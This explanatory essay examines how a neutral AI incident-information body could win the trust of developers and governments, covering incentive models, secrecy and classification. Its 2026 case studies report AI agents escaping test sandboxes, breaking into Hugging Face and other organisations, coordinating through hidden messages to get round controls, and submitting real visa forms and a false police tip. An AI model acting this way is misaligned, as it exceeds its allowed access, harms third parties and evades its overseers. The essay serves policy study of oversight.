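# How a neutral AI information body could earn enough trust to receive sensitive information

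## What a neutral AI information body is and what it would hold

A neutral AI information body is an organisation that receives sensitive information about AI systems from several parties, analyses it, and passes on what others need to manage the risks. The parties that give it information, called contributors, may be companies, governments or individuals. The most important are the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are usually the first to learn that a model has misbehaved, that someone has found a way around its safeguards, or that it has acquired a dangerous skill. No organisation yet does all of this for AI, but several do parts of it, and people have been proposing fuller versions since at least 2023.

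The work has five steps: receive, check, analyse, warn and publish. Suppose a developer discovers that a certain kind of web page, when an AI agent reads it, makes the agent drop its instructions and send private files to a stranger. The body receives the developer's report, and its staff check whether they can reproduce the fault and whether somebody has already reported it. They analyse it by looking for the same pattern in reports from other developers and working out a common cause. Then they privately warn the companies whose products probably share the weakness. Once a fix exists, they publish a general account, after removing the details that would reveal whose product it was (de-identification). The developer gives up control of the information at the first step, and more people learn about the flaw at each step, so the body needs trust before it can do anything else.

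### Sharing, reporting and response

Discussions of such a body tend to conflate three activities. The clearest attempt to separate them is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Its purpose is to help them learn together and prevent harm.

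Incident reporting starts only after a defined event. Information goes one way, typically from a company to a regulator or oversight body, within a set period and usually because the law requires it. The reporting is meant to show the authority how safe the industry is.

Incident response means containing and repairing the damage in real time. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams do most of it, with outside help in serious cases. Who shares what information with whom varies from case to case.

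Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or breached a limit set for it. A near miss could have become an incident but did not. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing and require reports only for events above a clear threshold. Under that scheme, an information body would mainly be a place to share information. It might also receive compulsory reports, but it would seldom run the response to an incident.

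Mixing up sharing and reporting does the most damage to trust. If a company describes a near miss to a sharing forum and the law treats that as the start of a duty to report, the company faces deadlines and questions it would have avoided by staying silent. The Forum warns that organisations in that position "will rationally limit what they share". A reporting law that covers a very wide range of events can have a similar effect. The authority gets more reports than it can read, companies interpret the vague wording differently, and an engineer who might have mentioned an odd result to a colleague at another organisation probably asks a lawyer first.

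Another problem with confusing reporting and response is that a legislature can impose a duty to report and assume it has gained the ability to act, when nobody receiving the reports has the staff or procedures to do anything with them.

The Frontier Model Forum has a stake in how "incident" is defined. Its members would bear most of any compulsory duty, so a narrow definition suits them. The boundary that protects candid sharing also gives a company a reason to call an incident a near miss and keep it in the voluntary channel. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, the Forum described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The argument about incentives does not depend on who makes it, though, and would apply equally to a university laboratory or a government agency with something embarrassing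 to disclose.

### The kinds of information at stake

The Forum's members share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats, and what they call capabilities of concern. A body that also served governments would hold at least three more kinds of information.

| Kind of information | Who holds it | Who needs it | What a leak would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | The developer or operator of the system; sometimes a government tester | Developers and operators of similar systems; regulators | Expose the contributor to lawsuits, penalties and bad press |
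| Vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data | Developers and outside researchers | Every developer whose model or software shares the flaw | Hand attackers a working method before a fix exists |
| Threats: who is attacking AI systems, and how | Company security teams; intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | Other likely targets | Tell the attackers that someone has noticed them |
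| Capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action | The developer, from tests before release | Agencies and infrastructure operators that must prepare defences; other developers close to the same capability | Show malicious users which model to try, and rivals what is coming |
| Training and computing details | Developers and the companies that rent them computing power | Evaluators; governments that want to anticipate the next models | Give away trade secrets and help thieves choose what to steal |
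| Government intelligence | National agencies | Developers and operators under threat | Reveal sources and methods |

The leaks in this table hurt different people. A leaked incident report hurts the contributor most, while a leak about an unfixed vulnerability mostly hurts people who never dealt with the body. The information also needs to stay secret for different lengths of time. A vulnerability is dangerous to disclose until it is fixed, after which disclosure is mostly useful, but the identity of an intelligence source may stay sensitive for decades. A single confidentiality rule for everything the body holds would therefore be too strict for some material and too loose for the rest.

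Some information comes from governments rather than companies. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute, which tests AI for the British government, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise.

Within a single government, too, the agency that needs information may not be the one that has it. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American power grids, banks and hospitals against hackers, had no access to Anthropic's model Mythos, although the National Security Agency was already using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, but without access CISA could not test the model itself.

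Collecting all this in one place creates a new danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for the US Congress of a June 2026 executive order on AI security, points out that a concentration of model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results. A contributor therefore has to consider what the recipient will ask for next as well as what it hands over.

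### From press databases to an AI-ISAC

Anyone can already look up AI failures in public catalogues kept by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The cases come mainly from the news and include a facial recognition error that led to the wrong person's arrest. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, judged that such cases are "likely a small fraction of the total". They gave no figure, and one would be hard to produce because nobody knows the total.

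Some of the gaps are predictable, though. Journalists rarely report near misses, because nobody was harmed. If a developer finds a dangerous capability before release, the public learns of it only if the developer discloses it. A news story can show that a system did harm without showing which safeguard failed, which is the information another developer could use. Croxton and colleagues also found the catalogues weak on classification, because the OECD's had no proper taxonomy of incident types and the Collaborative applied its taxonomies only to aggregated data. They still thought both catalogues were useful for holding developers to account in public.

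Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had made the related complaint in 2023 that cataloguing harms from media reports does not prevent them. Shrishak wanted developers and operators to report near misses, including how someone stopped a serious incident in time, and proposed copying aviation, where reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. That year, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues argued for a Global AI Observatory, modelled loosely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would assemble facts about AI for all governments and leave regulation to them.

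Croxton and colleagues proposed a more detailed national version, the AI Incident Reporting Hub. It would be voluntary, probably hosted by NIST, and would take reports from companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public. It would cover both incidents and "hazards", the OECD's term for situations that could plausibly lead to an incident. The forms would accept a lot of information but require very little, and contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Contributors who agreed to share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

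In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a later memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto argued that Congress should create the hub by statute, because a law could guarantee confidentiality and give contributors confidence that the hub would last. Two 2024 bills moved in that direction, but neither became law. The Secure AI Act would have set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The other bill, which a House committee approved, called only for a study of the idea.

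The Trump administration then chose a different model, the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). An ISAC is a hub through which the owners and operators in one sector, such as water or finance, exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators.

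The IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology sector, objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that nobody has built an ISAC for phishing, and that the government can already share its intelligence through existing channels. As an existing centre, the IT-ISAC has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is good where criminals use AI against ordinary companies. The argument is weaker for flaws and dangerous capabilities inside the models, because the people who understand those work at a few developers and would not go to a water company's ISAC to discuss them.

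The AI-ISAC's status has been unclear since. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, called it "a pre-decisional memo", with several options open and no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reports that he also hoped to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's efforts. These appear to be the latest official statements on the centre.

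Meanwhile, the US government has launched other efforts. In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that was already taking in reports of software vulnerabilities. Its scope is narrower than the AI-ISAC's. Gold Eagle handles software flaws that AI has discovered, and companies should still report active cyber incidents elsewhere, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. In October President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). By 12 November the task force was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI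 Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). In early November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA, the agency with the most experience of such arrangements, was still absent from public discussion of the task force.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed to settle who leads by naming AI a critical infrastructure sector and putting CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), a former homeland security official predicts a turf war over any choice of who leads.

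### What "neutral" can mean

A body can be neutral in at least three ways, and it may have one kind of neutrality without the others.

A neutral AI information body may have no power to fine or prosecute anyone. Croxton and colleagues preferred NIST partly for this reason, since it writes standards rather than regulating companies. They compared it to NASA, which runs the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the aviation regulator. But a host's lack of enforcement power is less reassuring if it can share reports with agencies that do have it. Under the same proposal, the hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. They would take steps to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward voluntarily, but a company's lawyers would want to know what those steps were.

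The body may have no commercial stake, meaning that it doesn't sell AI or answer to those who do. The Frontier Model Forum cannot punish anyone, but it belongs to companies that compete with one another. A government body avoids that problem, but the think tank CNAS (2025) observed that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. A body that keeps its distance from those companies may struggle to understand what they send it.

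A neutral body may also have no national allegiance. NIST has one, and so would the AI-ISAC. Gold Eagle is even less neutral in this sense. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described it as housed in the Treasury with support from the Pentagon, and the Treasury also enforces American sanctions. Even domestic companies may hesitate to report to it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, a former government security chief said there was little detail about what protection companies would get for reporting voluntarily. A global observatory would be more neutral in this way, but few governments would send it their intelligence.

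The kind of neutrality that matters most depends on the contributor. A developer that fears prosecution will look at the body's enforcement powers, a small developer will check whether its larger rivals sit on the board, and a foreign government will consider whose laws the staff must obey.

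## Why companies hold information back

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Over the next three months, Anthropic disclosed several smaller break-ins by its own models and a false tip that one of the models had sent to the Philadelphia police. These disclosures gave outsiders information they could use against the two companies. The companies' experience shows what a developer risks by reporting, and the delays and gaps in their disclosures show some of what developers prefer to withhold.

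### What a developer stands to lose

The most obvious worry is a lawsuit. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and the best evidence is often what its staff knew and when. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Companies often run an investigation through their lawyers because a court may then treat the working papers as confidential, but the lawyers then also decide who else may read them. In its later technical report on the break-in, for example, OpenAI described its outside security experts as "retained to assist counsel".

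OpenAI had a particular reason for care when it came forward as the source of the attack, because Hugging Face had already filed a complaint with law enforcement about an intruder it could not identify. Hugging Face's chief executive said OpenAI had meant no harm, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

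Regulators can use the same report to see where to look next. After Anthropic's October disclosures, a White House task force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the task force did not make clear what penalties a company would face for failing to do so. A company's lawyers therefore have to guess at the penalties, and they will probably assume they are high.

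Trade secrets are a harder problem in AI than in ordinary software. Public catalogues of software flaws mostly cover programs that anyone can obtain, so an expert can inspect the faulty part even if it is proprietary. Attacks on AI systems often work through the data or the model, which the owner keeps confidential. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) concludes that there is as yet no straightforward way to share or reproduce an AI vulnerability without disclosing the data or the model. To prove that a few poisoned documents made its model misbehave, for example, a developer may have to hand over the documents, the model or both. The paper proposes an independent third party to oversee such reporting. Of the nine AI incident collections it examined, only three took direct submissions and only one used anonymous reports.

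But companies sometimes keep information secret only to protect their reputations. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, objects to this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a commentary on the Linux Foundation's proposed exchange for AI security findings. Accascina accepts that some reasons for withholding information are legitimate, but argues that embarrassment and commercial inconvenience should not count as threats to public safety, and that the organisation involved should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

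A reasonable test of a trade-secrecy claim is whether a rival could use the detail. A rival could copy a training method, but it would gain nothing from learning when an engineer first saw a warning. In its July disclosure and the updates a week later, OpenAI outlined how its models had reached the internet. It left out that monitoring tools had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, which it revealed only in the technical report. The investigation was a few days old in July, so OpenAI may not yet have worked out the sequence of events. But the dates were embarrassing and would not have helped a rival, so trade secrecy would have been a poor reason to withhold them.

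The damage to a company's reputation can start at once. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported within two days that the incident had prompted fresh calls for curbs on AI. A partial account then brings demands for more detail. By 24 July, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI faced growing calls to explain more. Five days later, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) compared the victim's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven bullet points. A listed company's share price can also fall the same day. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so it also has investors to consider before it reports anything.

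Rivals can also use a company's disclosure to their advantage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) commended OpenAI for its disclosure, then listed how Anthropic's own incidents differed. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake. The comparison was accurate, and it also made Anthropic look better.

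Competition law can also discourage companies from sharing information with rivals. Companies are not allowed to agree to fix prices or hold back products, and an authority can treat an exchange of commercial plans as evidence of such an agreement. A warning about a poisoned dataset carries little of this risk. But suppose one developer tells another that its next model can help design a pathogen and that it will therefore delay the release by three months. If the other developer also delays, they have arguably restricted supply together. Even if no authority would bring a case, cautious lawyers may keep engineers out of such conversations, which matter a great deal for safety.

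Some of the information isn't the developer's to share. Its logs contain customers' prompts and files, which business contracts commonly require it to keep confidential. Suppliers and victims also have secrets to protect. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's October report, leaves the affected organisations unnamed and limits the detail about each case, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In July, Anthropic had promised to release one lightly redacted transcript of a break-in but held back the others to protect the victims.

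Finally, hackers might break into the information body. OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face, which also stores material for many organisations, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. The information body would similarly attract intruders if it kept a list of unfixed AI flaws.

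Well-funded organisations with strong security teams are also vulnerable. The Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database lists a case from October 2026 in which a security firm that Anthropic had invited to test its defences used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal business systems through another firm's software. Anthropic confirmed limited access to contact details and basic account records. Contributors have good reason to prefer to keep their data on their own systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said one benefit of using its own computers to analyse the attack was that the credentials in the logs never left them.

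### When reporting pays

One inequality, the reporting condition, brings these worries together. A company that cares only about its own interests reports if

B + dF > pL + c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | What the company gets back for reporting, such as warnings from others | $2 million |
| d | The chance that somebody detects its silence | Any |
| F | The penalty for silence | $0 |
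| p | The added chance that somebody exposes the report or uses it against the company | 5% or 0.5% |
| L | The resulting loss | $200 million |
| c | The cost of preparing and sending the report | $0.5 million |

If p is 5%, the expected loss is $10 million. Preparing the report costs another $0.5 million, so the company would face an expected cost of $10.5 million for a benefit of $2 million, and it stays silent. If p is 0.5%, the expected loss is $1 million and the total cost is $1.5 million, so the company gains by reporting. It breaks even when p is 0.75%.

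The figures are invented, but the pattern is the same whenever L is much larger than B. In the 5% case, doubling B to $4 million would not persuade the company to share, but cutting p tenfold would. Penalties for silence work only if somebody can detect it. To change the company's decision in the 5% case, the chance of detection times the fine (dF) has to exceed $8.5 million. That takes a fine of just over $17 million if the chance of detection is one in two, but more than $425 million if it is one in fifty.

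A new body would find it hard to prove that p is low. Even after it has handled 100 reports without a leak or misuse, the risk could still be about 3% per report, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. It would take around 400 clean reports to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below the break-even point in the example. Until then, contributors have to judge the body by its rules and staff, and each will judge differently. The executive who signs off on the report may also give the risk more weight than it has in the inequality, since a $200 million loss could end a career.

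Because p measures only the added risk, it depends on what would have happened without a report. Reporting adds very little to the chance of a lawsuit if the victim is about to discover the culprit anyway, but it accounts for nearly all of the risk if nobody outside the company would otherwise find out.

B is low because most of the benefit of a report goes to other people. The company already knows about its own incident and has probably fixed the cause. If its report would save 20 other organisations $2 million each, the company counts none of that $40 million. In the 5% case, it keeps quiet to avoid a cost of $10.5 million, although society as a whole would be better off if it reported. The gap between the company's interest and society's is wider still, because some of L is compensation, which transfers money from the company to the people it harmed without making society poorer.

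This happened in July 2026. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its own records for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three, the earliest from April, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Those organisations found out because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, but all OpenAI received in return was a line of praise from a competitor.

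### Why rivals might share anyway

Economists studied this problem when the US government was encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) for cybersecurity. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled firms that each spend money to lower their own chance of a breach. When the firms share what they learn, part of each firm's spending also protects the other. Each firm can then reach the same level of security for less money, so it spends less. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on whether the protection gained from sharing makes up for the lower spending. If both firms keep to the sharing agreement, both are better off.

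But each firm does better still by taking the other's information and giving none of its own. Suppose that sharing costs a firm $3 million in risk and saves its rival $5 million. If both share, each gains $2 million. If only one shares, it loses $3 million and the other gains $5 million. Whatever the other does, each firm is $3 million better off staying silent, so both stay silent and gain nothing. Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing arrangements need some added incentive to stop firms free-riding. One option is to give more information to those who contribute more, as Croxton and colleagues proposed for their incident hub.

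Gal-Or and Ghose, in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), added competition for customers. In their model, two firms with similar but not identical products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Better security attracts customers, while sharing risks a harmful leak. A firm that shares more has reason to invest more, and vice versa. Sharing is also worth more to larger firms and in more competitive industries. The result about competition is surprising, since one would expect fierce rivals to share least. It arises partly because firms that improve security have less need to compete on price when customers value security.

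This economic model predicts that frontier developers will be keen to share, because they are large and sell similar products, but there are two reasons to doubt that. The model relies on customers noticing and rewarding better security, which is difficult when they can't see inside an AI model or a test environment. It also treats the harm from a leak as an ordinary business cost, whereas the reporting condition allows for a single enormous loss. The economic model therefore fits a routine exchange of attack patterns better than a company's admission that its own AI model has broken into another company.

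A company's willingness to share safety knowledge also depends on whom the public blames for an accident. If an accident at one developer makes people distrust all AI companies, each company has a reason to help its rivals avoid one. But competitors have a reason to keep their safety knowledge to themselves if customers leave the careless developer for them. Both can happen at once, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, there were calls for curbs on the whole technology, which suggests that developers share at least the political consequences.

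### Why silence does not always look suspicious

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981 of a well-known argument that companies will disclose information without any help. In this argument, sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free. They can keep quiet but can't lie. Buyers first assume that a silent seller has average goods, so every seller with better goods speaks up. This lowers the average quality among the silent sellers, so the best of them speak up too, and the process repeats until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from speaking. Silence "unravels" because buyers come to assume that a silent seller has the worst goods.

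This argument doesn't work for AI incidents because it requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, and in AI they usually don't. If it did work, a neutral body would have little to do. Ronald Dye worked out in 1985 what happens when some sellers have nothing to disclose. Suppose that developers' true safety records are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that a quarter of developers have never checked their logs. Outsiders can't tell a developer that hasn't checked from one that is hiding something. In equilibrium, the worst third of the developers that have checked stay silent. They make up half of the silent group and average one sixth, while those that never checked average one half. The whole silent group therefore averages one third, and a developer that scores below this would only hurt itself by disclosing its score.

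Other assumptions fail as well. Disclosure has drawbacks, which make up the right-hand side of the reporting condition, so a company with a slightly better record than its silent peers may not bother. A developer also cannot easily prove that it has had *no* incidents, because it would have to open its logs to somebody. And people may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal or withhold a number. Players often withheld low numbers, and the players who had to guess a withheld number guessed too high.

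A company can also choose whether to look for incidents. Searching old logs costs money and may turn up something the company then has to report or conceal. If it expects reporting to go badly, it is safer not to look.

### What happened in 2026

The table gives the dates for the main cases. They come from the developers' own accounts, including Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and from the task force statement that Curi and colleagues published. For the Philadelphia case, Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026) gives the date of the false tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date of the notice to the police.

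| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (it could reach only two of them) | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
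| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| 20 visa applications to the State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

OpenAI came forward quickly once it knew, which is consistent with the reporting condition. Hugging Face had published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face already had the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Staying silent could have delayed OpenAI's identification only briefly, so coming forward added almost nothing to its risk.

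By late May, weeks before the break-in, some OpenAI staff had noticed that agents were leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages to the test environments, and that some had reached the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alarm led responders to the same kind of activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the program. OpenAI shut down that copy of Artifactory and told the program's maker about the flaw on 6 July, but it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents began using a different flaw to get out.

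At this stage, OpenAI reported a software flaw to the one company that could fix it, which is a well-established practice with a clear benefit and little legal risk. It did not report the stranger finding, that agents were cooperating to get round their controls. Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to be the reason. OpenAI says the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. A company can decide whether to report something only after somebody has recognised it as reportable, so a shared definition of a near miss might have helped here more than any promise of confidentiality.

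Anthropic's July disclosure is harder to explain by self-interest. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the chance of detection was low, and there was no obvious penalty for silence. On a narrow reading of the condition, Anthropic should have said nothing. One explanation is that OpenAI had just admitted to a more serious case, so Anthropic stood to lose less by admitting to its own. Another is that Anthropic's models had taken credentials from real companies, which needed to know, and once Anthropic had told them, it could not be sure of keeping the matter secret. Anthropic also presents itself as a safety-minded company, so B probably includes the value of looking honest. And its staff may have thought that disclosure was the right thing to do, a motive the inequality leaves out.

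This looks a little like unravelling, because one developer's disclosure made the others' silence more suspicious. Curi and colleagues noted in October that such posts from the big AI companies had been increasing for several weeks. But the process depended on a victim catching the first intrusion. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, observed that in each of these cases the public knew nothing until the companies chose to speak, whereas air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake without waiting for a report. Flores also doubted that legislators would offer AI companies the partial immunity that pilots get, given that summer's run of failures.

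The October disclosures were about smaller incidents, but they went worse for Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it 20 times. The department processed none of the applications, and the false murder tip had gone to the Philadelphia police's spam folder. These incidents would probably have been easy to keep quiet. Anthropic reported them, and the White House task force publicly described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

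Much of the anger was about delay. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a lag of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. The actual gap between the tip and the notice was 81 days, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. Once it found out, it took perhaps one to two weeks to tell the police. Better monitoring would shorten the time before the company finds out, while the reporting condition directly affects only the time it then takes to tell the police.

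A company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them. In July Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 records of tests, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company came across these transcripts, which recorded the fourth break-in, in August while preparing material for an outside reviewer. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The visa applications and the murder tip still did not come to light until late September.

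A company did report in each of these cases, so they can show how quickly and how fully developers report, but not how often developers stay silent.

### Whether liability makes companies more or less candid

In the autumn of 2026, the American debate turned to making developers pay for the harm their models cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). The reasoning is that a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend more on preventing them. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents show how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between the developer and the customer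 who deployed the model.

Greater liability discourages reporting because it raises L. If L in the earlier example goes from $200 million to $400 million, the break-even p falls from 0.75% to 0.375%, and a body that was just trustworthy enough before no longer is. Uncertainty about L also discourages reporting, because a company that can't estimate L will plan for a bad case. So a policy that makes developers more careful can also make them report less, and other developers then can't learn from the accidents that still happen.

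A company's risk from reporting also depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to prove carelessness, so a frank account of what the engineers knew is especially dangerous to the company. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) says support for this approach was growing by October, and compares it to the rule in many places for people who keep tigers. The engineers' knowledge would then matter less in court, so a report on *why* an accident happened would add less to the company's risk. Revealing *whose* model caused the harm would still be very costly, and if no victim has noticed the incident, this is the fact the company most wants to hide.

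Kahn lists other drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. Supporters of liability could reply that a company caught hiding an accident should pay far more than one that disclosed it, which would raise F along with L. That helps only if the hidden accident is likely to be discovered, and in Philadelphia the evidence was in a spam folder. The conflict would ease if the law let victims sue over the harm but kept what a company tells the information body out of court.

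## Why governments hold information back

A government's possible loss from reporting, L in the reporting condition, is mostly something money can't replace, such as an informant or a military advantage, because a government has no share price and is hard to sue over what its spies knew. A government also holds information that no company has, including what rival states are doing with AI and how well AI works in its own armed forces.

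### What a report can give away

Governments sometimes hold information back because acting on it can reveal how they got it. In the Second World War, British codebreakers read enemy messages that gave the positions of supply ships in the Mediterranean. Before attacking, the Allies often sent a plane over the ships so that the enemy would think the plane had found them. Warnings about AI carry the same risk. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from a foreign team's private messages that the team is poisoning a public dataset. If an information body tells developers to drop that dataset, the team will wonder how anyone knew. Without a believable cover story for the warning, the agency may lose its access to the messages.

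A report about a government's own systems can reveal even more. Suppose an army reports that a model update stopped its logistics planning for two days. A reader would learn that the army plans its logistics with AI, which company supplies the model and how long the army takes to recover. An enemy could then attack the supplier instead of the army, and the supplier could raise its prices.

Sensitive information can also reach a rival state without anyone leaking it. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. If the information body warned a company that sells in China about a flaw in its product, the company might have to tell the Chinese government before it could fix the flaw.

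Officials also fear embarrassment, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell when that is the real motive. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report on security grounds, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and missing heat shields but contained very little about the secret equipment. The Air Force may sincerely have thought that any detail of the flight would help the Soviet Union, and in 2005 an appeals court declined to call its claim a fraud. Some governments do publish their own failures, as the British AI Security Institute did in August 2026.

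### Classification and originator control

Governments classify information by how much damage its release would do. The 2009 US executive order on classification sets three levels: Confidential, if release could be expected to damage national security; Secret, if the damage would be serious; and Top Secret, if it would be exceptionally grave. People may read classified information only if they have a clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and need the information for their work. The order forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but most of the people who could enforce this rule work for the same government.

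These rules would cause problems for an international body, because many of its staff would be foreigners whom the supplying government would not clear. If the body hired only people with clearances, governments could effectively remove staff they disliked by withdrawing their clearances.

Under originator control, even a cleared recipient needs the supplier's permission to pass information on. (GISAID, a database of virus genomes, gives contributors some weaker rights over how others use their data.) Originator control encourages governments to share, but it can leave the recipient with a warning it can't use. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was questioning Iran about documents that suggested past weapons research. Member states had supplied the documents, and the agency reported that it had no authority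 to give Iran copies of much of the material. Iran called the documents forgeries, and the agency had to press for answers about papers that Iran could not properly examine.

The problem gets worse when a body combines reports, because every supplier then has a veto. If each agrees to release 80% of the time, independently of the others, an analysis that draws on three suppliers can be released about half the time, and one that draws on ten only 11% of the time. Intelligence agencies have a partial remedy called a tearline. The supplier writes a less sensitive summary below a line, and the recipient may pass on only that part. An information body could ask for such a summary with every classified report, so that it wouldn't have to negotiate what it can share during an emergency.

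### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

A government that discovers a software flaw can tell the maker, who then fixes it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Officials from several agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and also helps protect government networks, runs the process's secretariat.

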